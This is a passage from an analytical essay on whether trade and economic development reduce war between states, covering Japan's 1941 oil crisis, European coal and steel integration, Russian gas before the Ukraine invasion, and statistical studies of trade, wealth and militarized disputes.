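Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, agreed that Liberman had shown popular resistance could not be taken for granted, but objected that Liberman's cases were biased toward countries that were easy to control. The sample includes only occupations in which the conqueror had won and begun extracting wealth, so it excludes countries such as Britain that fought off an invader. A population that gives up quickly in battle may also resist less under occupation.

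Liberman's only case after 1945, the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, is his weakest. A 1988 report found that the Soviet Union was subsidizing its East European allies by $17 billion a year, which shocked the Soviet premier. Liberman argued that the allies' military spending was worth more than the subsidies, but Brooks doubted that their armies would have been loyal or effective in a war with NATO.

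His larger argument is that changes in advanced economies have made conquest less rewarding, even if nobody resists. Germany could once take over a French car industry that made most of its own parts. Today a conqueror might capture a transmission factory while the engines, body panels and suspension came from three other countries. The conqueror would have to build the missing plants, buy the parts abroad or sell transmissions to foreign companies that were already looking for a safer supplier.

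Knowledge-based industries pose other difficulties for a conqueror, who can ship machinery home but may have little use for it without the people trained to run it. New products need investors willing to take risks, and a conqueror cannot credibly promise not to confiscate the profits. Shirking is harder to detect in engineers than in miners, and close supervision tends to discourage invention. Companies also increasingly develop technology with foreign partners, so an invader may capture only part of it. By one count, new agreements in information technology and biotechnology rose from 6.5 a year in the early 1970s to 271 a year in the mid-1980s.

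When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its troops found that the banks had already sent their deposits abroad electronically. Iraq also captured Kuwait's oilfields, which couldn't be moved, and a military coalition had to retake them. Brooks limited his argument to the most advanced countries. His *Producing Security* (2005) developed it into a broader case that multinational production stabilizes relations among the great powers but not necessarily among poorer states.

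The argument is persuasive but largely deductive, since no one has conquered a highly advanced economy since 1945. Brooks considered none of his individual points decisive. He also conceded that a captured factory would give its new owner leverage if buyers had few other suppliers, as buyers of Taiwan's most advanced chips do. The difficulties with skilled workers would matter less if AGI could replace those workers.

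### Trade expectations and Japan's decision for war

Even if conquest is a poor investment, a government may choose it when expecting to lose access to what the country now buys peacefully. In *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, Snyder (2015) contrasts the liberal case for commercial peace with the realist view that dependence makes states vulnerable and tempts them to seize the resources they need. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland argues that dependence can lead to peace or war, depending on a state's trade expectations, meaning its leaders' beliefs about future access to markets and supplies.

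Suppose continued trade would be worth 100 to a country, while losing it would leave the country 100 worse off than if it had never relied on trade. If its leaders see a 90 percent chance that trade will continue, peace is worth 80 to them. If they see a 20 percent chance, peace is worth −60, and they would prefer a war worth −20. If the country were twice as dependent, peace would be worth 160 at the higher chance and −120 at the lower one. Dependence therefore makes an optimistic government more peaceful and a pessimistic one more likely to choose war, even if both trade equally today.

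Japan in 1941 is the theory's best-known case. Japan bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1940 the United States began to restrict exports of aviation fuel and high-grade scrap metal, and in September, after Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, it stopped all sales of scrap iron and steel. President Franklin Roosevelt still allowed sales of ordinary oil, partly because he feared an embargo would drive Japan to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

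In July 1941 Japan occupied southern Indochina, gaining bases within reach of those oilfields. Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, and American officials then refused to release money for oil. Britain and the Dutch colonial government imposed similar restrictions. Japan had stored enough oil for roughly two years, or less if it went to war.

The embargo led Japan's government to set deadlines for deciding on war. In early September its leaders agreed to prepare for war if talks with Washington made no progress by October. On November 5 they decided to attack in early December unless they had reached a settlement. Prime Minister Hideki Tojo warned that if Japan waited, it would become "a third-class nation after two or three years". Naval planners put the Japanese fleet at about 70 percent of American strength and expected that to fall to 30 percent by 1944.

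Japan offered to leave southern Indochina if the United States sold it oil and stopped helping China. On November 26 Secretary of State Cordell Hull asked Japan to withdraw from both China and Indochina. Eleven days later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

These decisions are better evidence against Angell's hopes than the outbreak of war in 1914. Japanese leaders knew that the American economy was several times the size of their own, and many doubted that Japan could win a long war. They chose war because they thought Japan was otherwise certain to decline. Japan captured the East Indies oilfields in early 1942, but by early 1945 American submarines had cut off nearly all its oil shipments home.

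It is less clear that the embargo explains the war. The United States restricted trade in response to Japanese conquests, and Japan could probably have restored its oil supply by giving up China. Its bleak expectations were partly a result of its own actions. The embargo does more to explain why Japan attacked in December 1941 than why it wanted an empire.

The Japanese army also began its expansion long before the oil embargo, invading Manchuria in 1931 and planning further conquests to secure materials for war production. Bollard, also in *The Economics of the Second World War*, writes that Finance Minister Korekiyo Takahashi resisted the army's budget demands until officers assassinated him. This fits the realist account better, since the officers wanted self-sufficiency while American oil was still for sale. Copeland can reply that American and European tariffs had already worsened Japan's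 prospects, but the assassination suggests that it mattered a great deal whose expectations governed policy.

Copeland examined great-power relations from 1790 to 1991, so he can't be accused of choosing only cases that help his argument. According to a review in Responsible Statecraft, he found that economic interdependence played a moderate to strong causal role in 30 of 40 periods. That count depends on his own reading of each case, and a government's expectations are hard to measure without looking at what it went on to do. Japan is unusual because records of its leaders' conferences show them discussing oil in detail.

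The theory also suggests that a government that uses trade as a threat, as the United States does with its controls on chip exports to China, can make war more likely. A review in Law & Liberty highlights what Copeland calls a "trade security spiral", in which one state projects power to protect its commerce and others see this as aggression. Roosevelt wanted to restrain Japan, but the embargo gave Japanese officers who favored war a deadline they could use to argue for it.

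### Coal and steel in Western Europe

France and Belgium had tried to take German coal by force in 1923, when they occupied the Ruhr to collect unpaid reparations. Miners and officials refused to cooperate, and Liberman himself concluded that the first phase of the occupation brought no significant gain. In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority. He said this would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

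The European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952 with France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as members. Besides lowering tariffs, it had an independent High Authority that could set common rules, collect production figures and fine companies. France gained more dependable access to Ruhr coal, and West Germany escaped the controls that the Allies had placed on its industry. Because coal and steel were essential to making weapons, the French and West German governments could also see whether the other was preparing for war. The Community therefore dealt with three causes of war discussed earlier: poor trade expectations, private information and promises that neither side could trust.

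France and Germany have not fought since 1945. They had gone to war in 1870, 1914 and 1939. If wars had continued at that average rate, the chance of none between 1945 and 2026 would be only about 3 percent. Something important changed, but the long peace does not show how much economic integration contributed.

Too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect of economic integration on peace between France and West Germany. The Allies had defeated and divided Germany, and both France and West Germany were democracies facing the Soviet Union. American troops were stationed in West Germany, which joined NATO in 1955. American protection also gave France less to fear from German recovery, so it may have both kept the peace and made integration possible.

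The case of Greece and Turkey suggests that neither an alliance nor a trade agreement is enough to secure peace. Both joined NATO in 1952, yet they came close to war over Cyprus in 1974 and again over two uninhabited islets in January 1996, a month after Turkey entered a customs union with the European Union. American mediation helped to end the second crisis. The comparison makes it hard to credit trade alone for peace among the Coal and Steel Community's members. It does not show that the Community was unimportant, because Greece and Turkey traded little with each other and had no shared control over an essential industry.

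### Russian gas and the invasion of Ukraine

West Germany tried a looser version of the same idea with Moscow. In 1963 Egon Bahr, an adviser to future chancellor Willy Brandt, called for "change through rapprochement" with the communist states, and politicians later spoke of change through trade. Soviet gas began to reach West Germany in 1973, under a deal that supplied the Soviet Union with German steel pipe. Supporters hoped that trade would make Soviet politics more open, and expected that Moscow would not endanger such a valuable source of income.

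The policy seemed to work for a long time. Gas kept flowing through the tensions of the early 1980s, and Copeland treats the Soviet Union's conciliatory policy later that decade as an example of a government acting on hopes of better trade. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Germany still backed Nord Stream 2, a second set of pipelines under the Baltic Sea that would carry gas around Ukraine. By 2021 Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports and 55 percent of Germany's.

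Judging by its behavior, Moscow probably expected the February 2022 invasion of Ukraine to bring a short war and limited sanctions, and expected Europe to complain about prices but keep buying gas. Gazprom, the state gas company, had let the European storage sites it controlled run unusually low in 2021. When Germany suspended Nord Stream 2 two days before the invasion, former president Dmitry Medvedev predicted that Europeans would soon pay €2,000 for a thousand cubic meters of gas. Yet Russia left about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves where Western governments could freeze them, and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said afterward that nobody had foreseen the freeze. Russian commanders had also planned for a quick victory.

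Medvedev was right about prices. Russia cut off gas to Poland and Bulgaria in April 2022 and stopped deliveries through the first Nord Stream pipeline by early September. The European gas price, which had been about €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021, briefly rose above €300.

But Europe found other supplies faster than most people had expected. It bought more gas from Norway and about three times as much liquefied gas from the United States as before the war. Germany opened its first floating import terminal in December 2022. Helped by a mild winter, the European Union used about 18 percent less gas between August 2022 and March 2023 than in the same months of recent years. By 2023 Russia's share of EU gas imports had dropped to about 15 percent. The change was expensive, and governments set aside more than €500 billion to protect households and companies, but the economic collapse that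 opponents of an embargo had predicted did not happen. In March 2022 economists led by Rüdiger Bachmann had estimated that losing Russian energy would reduce Germany's output by between 0.5 and 3 percent.

The hope that trade would liberalize Russia clearly failed, since its government became more repressive while the trade grew. It is harder to judge whether the invasion also refutes the claim that interdependence restrains states. Russia attacked Ukraine, with which its trade had declined since 2014, and it has not gone to war with Germany. European trade could have prevented the invasion only if Moscow had believed that Europe would give up that trade for Ukraine's sake.

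Europe's heavy dependence on Russian gas made its threat to cut off trade less believable. Suppose Russia would lose 100 if trade stopped, and Moscow saw a 20 percent chance that Europe would stop it. The expected loss from invading would be 20. If twice as much trade raised the potential loss to 200 but made Europe so reluctant to act that the chance fell to 5 percent, the expected loss would drop to 10. Stopping gas purchases also required governments to impose hardship on their own voters. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, by contrast, private lenders withdrew their money from Berlin without waiting for a government to decide.

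Europe was also more dependent than Russia in the short term, because it could not quickly replace pipeline gas in winter. Russia earned more than three times as much from oil as from pipeline gas in 2021, and could send oil to India and China by tanker. High prices gave it a record trade surplus in 2022. Over a longer period Russia was more exposed, because its western gas pipelines led only to Europe. Its pipeline sales there fell by about 80 percent between 2021 and 2023, and Gazprom made its first annual loss in more than two decades. But the Russian government had expected to win within weeks, so it had little reason to worry about long-term losses.

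Copeland's theory is of only limited help here. Russia's trade prospects looked good in late 2021, with high prices and a newly finished pipeline, so by his reasoning it should have been cautious. One could argue that Moscow feared Europe's plans to burn less gas, or the loss of Ukraine to the European market. Those fears may have been real, but the theory is difficult to test if anyone applying it can choose among so many expectations after the event.

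The lopsided energy trade better explains why Moscow thought it could bear the consequences of the war, but balanced trade might not have prevented it. In July 2021 President Putin published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. A leader who believed that strongly enough might have accepted the loss of the European gas market even if he had foreseen it.

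## Statistical studies of trade and armed conflict

Russia invaded Ukraine despite its trade with Europe, but one case cannot show how often trade prevents war. Researchers try to measure this by comparing thousands of pairs of states, most of which never fought. In 1980, the economist Solomon Polachek published the first fairly large study, which covered 841 pairs over ten years and found less conflict between states that depended more on trade with each other. According to Thoenig's review of the research, many later studies found the same, some found no effect, and a few found that trade made conflict more likely.

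### How the studies work

A typical data set has one row for each dyad-year, meaning a pair of countries in a given year. The row for India and Pakistan in 1965, for example, would record their trade, the distance between them, how strong and how democratic each was, and whether they had a militarized dispute that year. Most researchers take their data on disputes from the Correlates of War project, which grades disputes by severity. Moving troops or violating a border counts as a display of force, a blockade or an attack counts as a use of force, and war is the highest grade.

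Military disputes between states are rare. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) covers 536,381 dyad-years (one pair of states in one year) from 1950 to 2000, of which 2,390, or 0.45 percent, involved a display of force or more serious hostility. Some researchers study only "politically relevant" pairs, which share a border or include a major power, because many pairs of states are too far apart or too weak to fight.

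Researchers usually divide the trade between two countries by each country's output, because a billion dollars of trade matters far more to Estonia than to the United States. These yearly figures don't measure expectations about future trade, which Copeland considers decisive.

The studies also have to account for other differences between pairs of states, especially distance. Suppose heavy trade lowers the yearly risk of a dispute from 5 to 4 percent between neighbors and from 0.5 to 0.4 percent between distant states. If 80 of 100 heavily trading pairs are neighbors, but only 20 of 100 lightly trading pairs are, the average risk is about 3.3 percent for heavily trading pairs and 1.4 percent for lightly trading pairs. Ignoring distance would make trade appear to more than double the risk, when it cuts the risk by a fifth among both neighbors and distant states.

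Alliances can bias estimates in the opposite direction. Allies tend to trade more and fight less, so a study that ignored alliances would overestimate how much trade reduces conflict. But a study that controls for them may underestimate it. If trade helps to create alliances, comparing only pairs with the same alliance status leaves out part of trade's benefit. In *International Friends and Enemies*, Kleinman, Liu and Redding (2020) examined whether countries move politically toward the partners they come to depend on, using China's economic rise and cheaper air travel as outside sources of change. Thoenig reads their results as evidence that economic dependence improves relations.

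### Reading a coefficient

Most of these studies use logistic regression, in which each coefficient describes a change in the odds of a dispute, meaning the chance that one happens divided by the chance that it does not. In one of their simplest regressions, Martin and his coauthors looked only at neighboring countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart. The coefficient on the logarithm of the pair's trade relative to output was −0.127. Doubling that trade therefore changes the odds as follows:

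new odds = old odds × 2^(−0.127) = old odds × 0.92

Pairs of countries within 1,000 kilometers of each other had a yearly dispute risk of around 5 percent. Doubling their trade would lower the odds of a dispute by about 8 percent, which would reduce the risk to about 4.6 percent. The data are compatible with a fall in the odds of anywhere between 2 and 14 percent.

This regression controls for little besides distance and years since the last dispute, so it cannot establish what trade causes. But the example shows that a statistically clear effect may still be small, and that it can sound larger when stated as a relative change. Cutting a risk from 5 percent to 4.6 percent is a relative fall of 8 percent and an absolute fall of 0.4 percentage points.

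### Why early studies disagreed

In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), Oneal and Russett studied politically relevant pairs of states between 1950 and 1985 and found that states were less likely to have disputes if they traded more with each other or with the world as a whole. In *The Kantian Peace* (1999), they extended the data back to 1885 and again found a strong effect of economic interdependence, as well as separate effects of democracy and shared membership in international organizations.

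In *Economic Interdependence*, Barbieri (1996) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for 1870 to 1938. Her 14,341 dyad-years included 270 disputes, a yearly risk of about 1.9 percent per dyad. Low to moderate interdependence seemed to reduce disputes, but extensive interdependence increased them, even after she allowed for shared borders, democracy, relative power and alliances. In a 2002 book, *The Liberal Illusion*, she extended the analysis to 1992 and more than 100,000 observations, and still disputed that trade promotes peace.

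The two sides meant different things by interdependence. Oneal and Russett measured trade dependence, a pair's trade as a share of national output, and used the figure for whichever state was less dependent. Barbieri started from trade share, the partner's portion of a country's total trade. Suppose country A has an output of 1,000 and total trade of 100, half of it with B. Its trade share with B is 50 percent, but its trade dependence is only 5 percent. Country C has the same output but total trade of 800, of which 100 is with D. Its trade share with D is only 12.5 percent, but its trade dependence is 10 percent. A therefore looks four times as tied to its partner as C does when measured by trade share, but only half as tied when measured by trade dependence.

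Trade share is trade dependence divided by openness, which is a country's total trade relative to its output. A high trade share can therefore mean that a country trades very little with anyone. In *Measure for Measure*, Gartzke and Li (2003) tested both measures with the same kind of regression. A higher trade share was associated with more disputes, and higher trade dependence with fewer. They concluded that the choice of measure was enough to explain the disagreement.

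Barbieri and Peters (2003), in *Measure for Mis-measure*, replied that Gartzke and Li had used measures incompatible with Barbieri's and had drawn mistaken conclusions from their mathematics. Oneal (2003), in *Measuring Interdependence and Its Pacific Benefits*, sided with Gartzke and Li and rejected trade share as a measure of economic interdependence. Hegre (2005), in *Identifying How Trade Matters in Empirical Studies of Interstate Conflict*, found Gartzke and Li's formula useful but thought some of their conclusions held only under very restrictive assumptions. Country size is one complication, because large countries tend to trade less relative to their output and get into more disputes, so openness may partly reflect small size.

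Results also depend on which pairs of countries a study includes and what it controls for. Bolivia and Nepal trade almost nothing and have no means of fighting each other. If a study does not control for distance, thousands of such pairs can make a lack of trade appear to favor peace. Martin and his coauthors criticize Barbieri for controlling for shared borders but not distance. Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, repeated their critics' analyses with data for 1950 to 1992 and concluded that trade still reduces conflict.

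The studies probably disagree mainly because they measure trade differently. The difference in periods explains less, because Oneal and Russett's longer study covers most of Barbieri's years and still finds that trade reduces disputes. Barbieri's result may still reflect a real risk that realists worry about. A country that buys few foreign goods but relies on one partner for most of them is exposed to pressure from that partner.

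Barbieri also reported that interdependence had no influence on the occurrence of wars, but her data contained only 14 wars. If half of her dyad-years had high trade, and high trade reduced the risk of war by 30 percent, we would expect about eight wars in the low-trade half and six in the high-trade half. That split could easily arise by chance even if trade had no effect. Her finding is therefore weak evidence about whether trade reduces the risk of war.

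### Conflict also reduces trade

Even with good measures, researchers can mistake the effect of conflict on trade for an effect of trade on conflict. If fighting drives traders away, pairs of countries that fight often will trade less, and the data will show the pattern that commercial peace theory predicts even if trade does nothing to prevent conflict. Levy and Barbieri (1999), in *Sleeping with the Enemy*, noted that most liberal and realist theories assume that serious conflict stops trade or cuts it substantially.

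Martin and his coauthors found that trade took about 17 years to return to its normal level after a dispute. In some of their estimates, trade also began to fall up to three years before the dispute. Last year's trade may therefore already reflect an old dispute or the expectation of a new one, so comparing it with this year's disputes does not rule out reverse causation.

Much milder friction can also reduce trade. France and the United States traded about 9 percent less after France opposed the American plan to invade Iraq in 2003, although no one expected them to fight. Countries whose leaders met the Dalai Lama traded less with China the following year. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, found large trade losses from armed conflict and from hostility over trade itself, but none from routine diplomatic quarrels. They estimate that worsening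 relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China.

One solution is to estimate two equations together. The first explains trade by the size of the two economies, the distance between them and any conflict. The second explains conflict by trade and other causes. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny did this in 2004. According to *Trade, Political Distance and the World Trade Organization* (2025), they found that conflict reduced trade, but trade did not measurably reduce conflict. Hyung Min Kim and David Rousseau also found no peace effect from trade in 2005.

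In *Trade Does Promote Peace*, Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) reanalyzed the data from both studies. They objected that one had left distance out of its conflict equation and the other had not properly allowed for the size or power of states. Leaving out distance amounts to assuming that it affects conflict only through trade. But distant states trade less and also have fewer reasons and less ability to fight, so omitting distance can make low trade appear to reduce conflict. When they corrected both equations, trade again reduced conflict, and conflict still reduced trade.

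This correction is convincing because few things predict disputes as well as distance does. But it makes the remaining effect harder to estimate. Distance and size are also the strongest influences on trade, so once both equations include them, researchers must find other reasons why some pairs of countries trade more than others. The results can depend heavily on which reasons they choose.

Hegre and his coauthors also argue on logical grounds that if violence damages commerce, trade should make conflict less likely, because otherwise leaders would be acting irrationally. This argument is too strong, because in Morrow's model of a crisis, rational leaders may be more willing to challenge an opponent if they know that trade will make that opponent reluctant to resist.

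### Trade with other countries

Martin and his coauthors asked why trade might promote peace between two partners when the growth of world trade had not made wars obviously rarer. They answered that a country can replace one partner with another. If country A buys a tenth of its goods from B and no one else sells them, losing B would hurt A badly. If ten other countries sell close substitutes, A loses much less, so it has less reason to make concessions in a dispute with B.

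They built this idea into a bargaining model with private information. In the model, a dispute is less likely to escalate when the two sides would together lose more from war. More trade between them raises those losses, while more trade with other countries lowers them. The same reasoning implies that growing world trade should make local wars more likely but a world war less likely, because a world war would cut each country off from many suppliers at once.

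To see how large these effects were, the three economists estimated what the risk of a dispute would have been in 2000 if trade had returned to its 1970 level. The table gives the average yearly risk for countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart, with everything except trade as it was in 2000.

| Trade between the two countries | Trade with other countries | Yearly risk of a dispute |
|---|---|---|
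| 2000 level | 2000 level | 4.46% |
| 1970 level | 2000 level | 4.81% |
| 2000 level | 1970 level | 3.41% |
| 1970 level | 1970 level | 3.67% |

Three decades of globalization raised the risk of armed conflict between nearby countries by about a fifth, from 3.67 to 4.46 percent. Trade with other countries raised the risk more than trade between the pair lowered it, even though trade relative to output had grown by 154 percent within the typical pair and by only 60 percent with other countries. For countries more than 2,000 kilometers apart, the effects were extremely small.

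The peaceful effect of trade between partners is less certain than the harmful effect of trade with others. Only the harmful effect remained when the economists compared each pair of countries with itself over time, which removes the influence of lasting differences such as history and culture. They attribute this to poor trade records for countries in conflict, which would hide a real peaceful effect. Their explanation is plausible because recording imports is a lower priority for governments at war.

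They then looked for changes in trade caused by events outside each pair of countries. European countries began granting tariff preferences to poorer countries in 1971, which encouraged those countries to trade outside their region. Growth in surrounding economies also gives some pairs more alternative suppliers than others. They found both effects again when they used only these sources of variation. But the growth of a nearby economy may also change the military balance or create a common threat, so it probably does not affect conflict through trade alone.

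Later studies have only partly supported these findings. Thoenig, one of the three economists, reports in his review that several papers confirmed them. Massimo Morelli and Tommaso Sonno used different trade data and found fewer disputes between two countries when their trade with each other was large relative to their trade with other countries. Because they used a ratio, it is impossible to tell which of the two kinds of trade produced the result. Vincent Vicard found that trade with other countries made disputes more likely to become wars, but found no significant effect of trade between the two countries. Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun concluded in 2016 that both kinds of trade reduce conflict.

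The evidence that dependence on a particular trading partner matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that openness to trade with everyone else is dangerous. It does not support the claim that any expansion of world trade will make the world more peaceful.

Trade agreements show a similar pattern. Costas Hadjiyiannis and colleagues found that they reduced conflict among members but increased it between members and outsiders. Vicard found that customs unions and common markets made a dispute about two thirds less likely to become a war, whereas simple free trade agreements had no such effect. His estimate controlled for the amount of trade, so he credits regular meetings and shared institutions, which let governments learn more about each other's intentions. This explanation fits the history of the Coal and Steel Community.

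### Natural experiments and the present balance

The best recent evidence that trade itself reduces conflict comes from Feng and colleagues' study of air freight from 1962 to 2014. Ships between Lithuania and Iraq must travel about 14,000 kilometers, but the direct air route is under 3,000. Cheaper air freight could greatly increase trade between the two countries but do little for trade between Germany and Norway, which already had a short sea route. No government chose this geography, and past quarrels cannot explain why some pairs of countries gained more from aviation than others.

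The researchers found the same pattern after 1985, when the opening of Soviet airspace shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia. According to CSIS, the largest reductions in conflict came in East and Southeast Asia, and trade also made governments less likely to see each other as rivals. The last result suggests that trade affects relations before a crisis begins, as well as decisions during one.

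Aviation moves people as well as goods, so some of the study's estimated benefit from trade may come from business travel, tourism, migration or easier diplomacy. The estimate that doubling trade cuts conflict by roughly 30 percent also comes from pairs of countries whose trade responded strongly to cheaper air freight, and it may not apply to neighbors that exchange coal and grain by rail. Because the method compares pairs with one another, it cannot measure how the total number of conflicts changes when all countries trade more with each other.

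*Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) finds a smaller effect. It sorts pairs of states into groups with different patterns of dispute. Trade slightly reduced the rate of disputes in two of the groups, but its overall influence was negligible. Distance, alliances, major-power status and differences in level of democracy mattered much more. The method is good at finding patterns, but it does not isolate changes in trade that arose from outside the two states' relationship, so the study is weaker evidence on whether trade itself reduces disputes.

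Averages may also hide the cases in which trade is most dangerous. *Microchips and sneakers* finds that the peaceful effect of trade in strategic goods can fade when a weaker state becomes better at turning its gains from trade into power. That shift could create the commitment problem Powell described, even as both countries grew richer.

Some researchers study military budgets instead of disputes. Michael Seitz and colleagues used data on 181 countries from 1993 to 2001 and estimated that lower trade costs between two countries led both to spend less on defense, which in turn allowed other countries to spend less. Another study found that the effect depends on whether a country trades with a rival or a friend. Lower spending is a benefit even if no war would have occurred, and the estimated decline conflicts with the simple contest model, in which a larger prize always leads to more arms.

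More trade between two countries probably lowers their risk of a dispute. The studies that deal best with reverse causation mostly find this, and the contrary findings rely on a measure that does not distinguish close ties from low openness. The size of the effect is much less certain. The air freight study implies a far larger reduction than the simple regression for neighboring countries, and it is unclear how much of the gap comes from better methods and how much from studying different pairs of countries. Many of these results are also compatible with Gartzke's alternative explanation, that development and open capital markets account for most of the reduction in conflict.

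### Most disputes are not wars

A militarized dispute can be part of ordinary bargaining. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) points out that some disputes may be posturing, and that more trade can lead to more contact and therefore minor incidents. Martin and his coauthors dropped boat seizures from their data because most concerned fishing grounds. If trade produces extra incidents at sea but makes governments more careful to contain them, it could increase disputes while reducing wars.

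Counts of disputes are also a poor measure of how destructive a rivalry is. Between 1816 and 2014, Ecuador and Peru had 27 recorded uses of force, none of which reached the level of war. France and Germany had only seven disputes in which either side used force, and all seven were wars. The same data contain a single use of force between Russia and Ukraine, eight years before the full-scale invasion.

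Wars make up about 0.16 percent of dyad-years between countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart, or roughly one in 600. If doubling trade reduced wars by 30 percent, it would prevent about one war in every 2,000 dyad-years. The benefit would be great across many countries and decades but almost impossible to detect in any one pair of countries.

Martin and his coauthors repeated their analysis for wars alone. Both kinds of trade had effects in the same direction as before, although the evidence for an effect of trade within the pair was weak. Their preferred sample contained 134 dyad-years of war, but a war among several countries counts once for every opposing pair, so the number of separate wars was smaller.

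Great-power wars are rarer still, and the nearest example since 1945 is the fighting between American and Chinese forces in Korea. The two countries traded very little then, were not in a nuclear standoff, and fought on a third country's territory. Applying the 30 percent estimate to a war between them today assumes that trade affects the risk of such a war as much as it affects the risk of a border clash, and there have been too few great-power wars to test that assumption.

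## Statistical studies of wealth, free markets and great-power peace

Rich market economies tend to trade more and to have fewer military disputes with one another, so what looks like an effect of trade on peace may be an effect of wealth or open markets. Gartzke tried to separate these influences in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007). His study is also among the closest things to a statistical test of the abundance argument, because he examined whether states fight less as they grow richer. His data cover about 387,000 dyad-years from 1950 to 1992.

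### Gartzke's explanation of the capitalist peace

Like Angell, Gartzke expected economic development to make conquest less attractive. A developed country can usually buy what a neighbor's land produces for less than it would cost to hold the land with soldiers. He measured development by the income per person of the poorer state in each pair.

He thought open capital markets helped by making threats more believable, much as breaking off valuable trade can. Suppose a government would lose 20 by publicly threatening war, because investors would move their money abroad. A government that would gain only 15 by getting its way will stay quiet, while one that would gain 40 will make the threat. Its opponent then has good reason to believe it and can offer a settlement. A country closed to foreign capital loses nothing by bluffing, so its opponent learns less from its threats. Gartzke measured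 openness with an index of government restrictions on foreign exchange and investment, drawn from International Monetary Fund (IMF) records.

He also expected states with similar interests to have less to fight about, and measured similarity by their votes in the UN General Assembly. This measure is hard to interpret because countries allied with the same superpower often voted alike during the Cold War, so it may reflect American and Soviet influence as much as any effect of markets.

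All three were associated with fewer disputes, and once Gartzke included them, democracy no longer had a clear effect. In his 2005 chapter for the Cato Institute, he reported that the least economically free countries were about 14 times as prone to conflict as the freest, and that economic freedom was about 50 times as effective as democracy in reducing violence. The figure of 14 compares the two ends of the scale, which contain few countries. The figure of 50 depends on dividing by democracy's very small effect. If economic freedom cut the risk by half, the ratio would be 50 if democracy cut it by 1 percent, but only 10 if democracy cut it by 5 percent.

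### Neighbors and distant rivals

Gartzke's result for income depends on distance. Higher incomes went with fewer disputes between neighbors but more disputes between states that don't share a border. To allow for this, he entered income in his regression twice, once alone and once multiplied by a variable that equals 1 for neighbors and 0 for everyone else:

effect of income on the log of the odds = b1 + b2 × neighbor

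He found that b1 was positive and that b2 was negative and larger in magnitude. If b1 were 0.1 and b2 were −0.3 (invented values), an extra unit of income would multiply the odds of a dispute by e^0.1, or about 1.11, for distant states and by e^(0.1 − 0.3), or about 0.82, for neighbors.

Whether growth then makes a country more peaceful depends on how many distant states it might have disputes with. Suppose a country has a 5 percent yearly risk of a dispute with each of five neighbors and a 0.5 percent risk with each of 100 distant states. It can expect 0.75 disputes a year. If every country gained one unit of income, its disputes with neighbors would fall from 0.25 to 0.21 a year, while its disputes with distant states would rise from 0.50 to 0.55. The total would hardly change.

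Gartzke's explanation is that wealth makes land less worth taking but also pays for ships, aircraft and bases. Rich countries still want to influence other governments, and they can send forces a long way to do it. The United States has not fought Canada or Mexico since 1945, but it has fought in Korea, Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan.

The finding that wealth reduces conflict between neighbors doesn't apply directly to the United States and China, which are not neighbors. The finding that wealth increases conflict between distant states may not apply strongly either, since both countries can already send forces across the Pacific, and extra income matters most to states that are just acquiring that ability. Even so, a finding about neighbors who no longer want each other's land is weak support for the abundance argument's prediction about two great powers competing for influence.

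### What Gartzke's regressions left out

Gartzke claimed to have explained away the democratic peace, the observation that democracies rarely fight each other, but his claim soon met strong criticism. In *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, Dafoe (2011) traced the claim to three problems with the regressions.

The most serious problem was missing data. The IMF had no figures on openness for the 1950s or for countries outside the fund, such as the Soviet Union. Gartzke's main results therefore left out observations before 1966 and those involving certain communist states. Suppose democratic pairs have a 0.4 percent yearly risk of a dispute and all other pairs average 1 percent. If two fifths of the other pairs are missing from the data, and those average 1.9 percent, the rest will average 0.4 percent. Democracy will then seem to make no difference, even though no other variable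 has accounted for its effect.

Dafoe also objected to Gartzke's controls for region, which limit how much researchers can learn by comparing one part of the world with another. If Western Europe became peaceful because its governments became democratic, controlling for Europe hides some of democracy's effect. Such controls have some justification, since Western Europe also had American protection, but they make a weak result for democracy hard to interpret. Finally, Gartzke had misspecified his controls for time, which researchers usually include because the risk of a new dispute falls the longer two states have been at peace.

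Dafoe concluded that the democratic peace remained one of the most robust associations in international relations. Wealth could also reduce conflict, but the abundance argument depends partly on which has the larger effect. If democracy accounts for most of the reduction, making an autocracy richer may do little to make it peaceful.

### Contracts instead of wealth

Michael Mousseau proposed a different economic explanation, in which peace depends on how people make their living. In a contract-intensive economy, most people get their goods, jobs and savings through contracts with strangers. They rely on the state to enforce those contracts impartially, and they do better when the strangers are prosperous. Under what he calls clientelism, people depend instead on a family, party, tribe or boss that rewards loyalty. They have little interest in impartial law and may gain when their group seizes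 something from another.

Mousseau's theory differs from Gartzke's in what it implies about governments. Mousseau, Orsun and colleagues (2013), in *Capitalism and Peace*, note that Gartzke and similar writers equate capitalism with free markets, whereas every modern contract-intensive economy has had a state that spent heavily to build its markets. The theory also attributes peace to dependence on contracts rather than to income. A government could make its supporters rich by handing out oil revenue without making them depend on contracts, and Mousseau would not expect that money to make the country more peaceful.

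Mousseau measures contract intensity by sales of life insurance. A life insurer pays only after its customer has died, when it has no future business with that customer to lose, so a policy is worth buying only if courts will enforce it. In *The Social Market Roots of Democratic Peace*, Mousseau (2009) argued that China and Russia lack contract-intensive economies and that the divide between countries with and without them would define great-power politics in the coming decade. In the same research, he found no deadly conflict between two contract-intensive economies.

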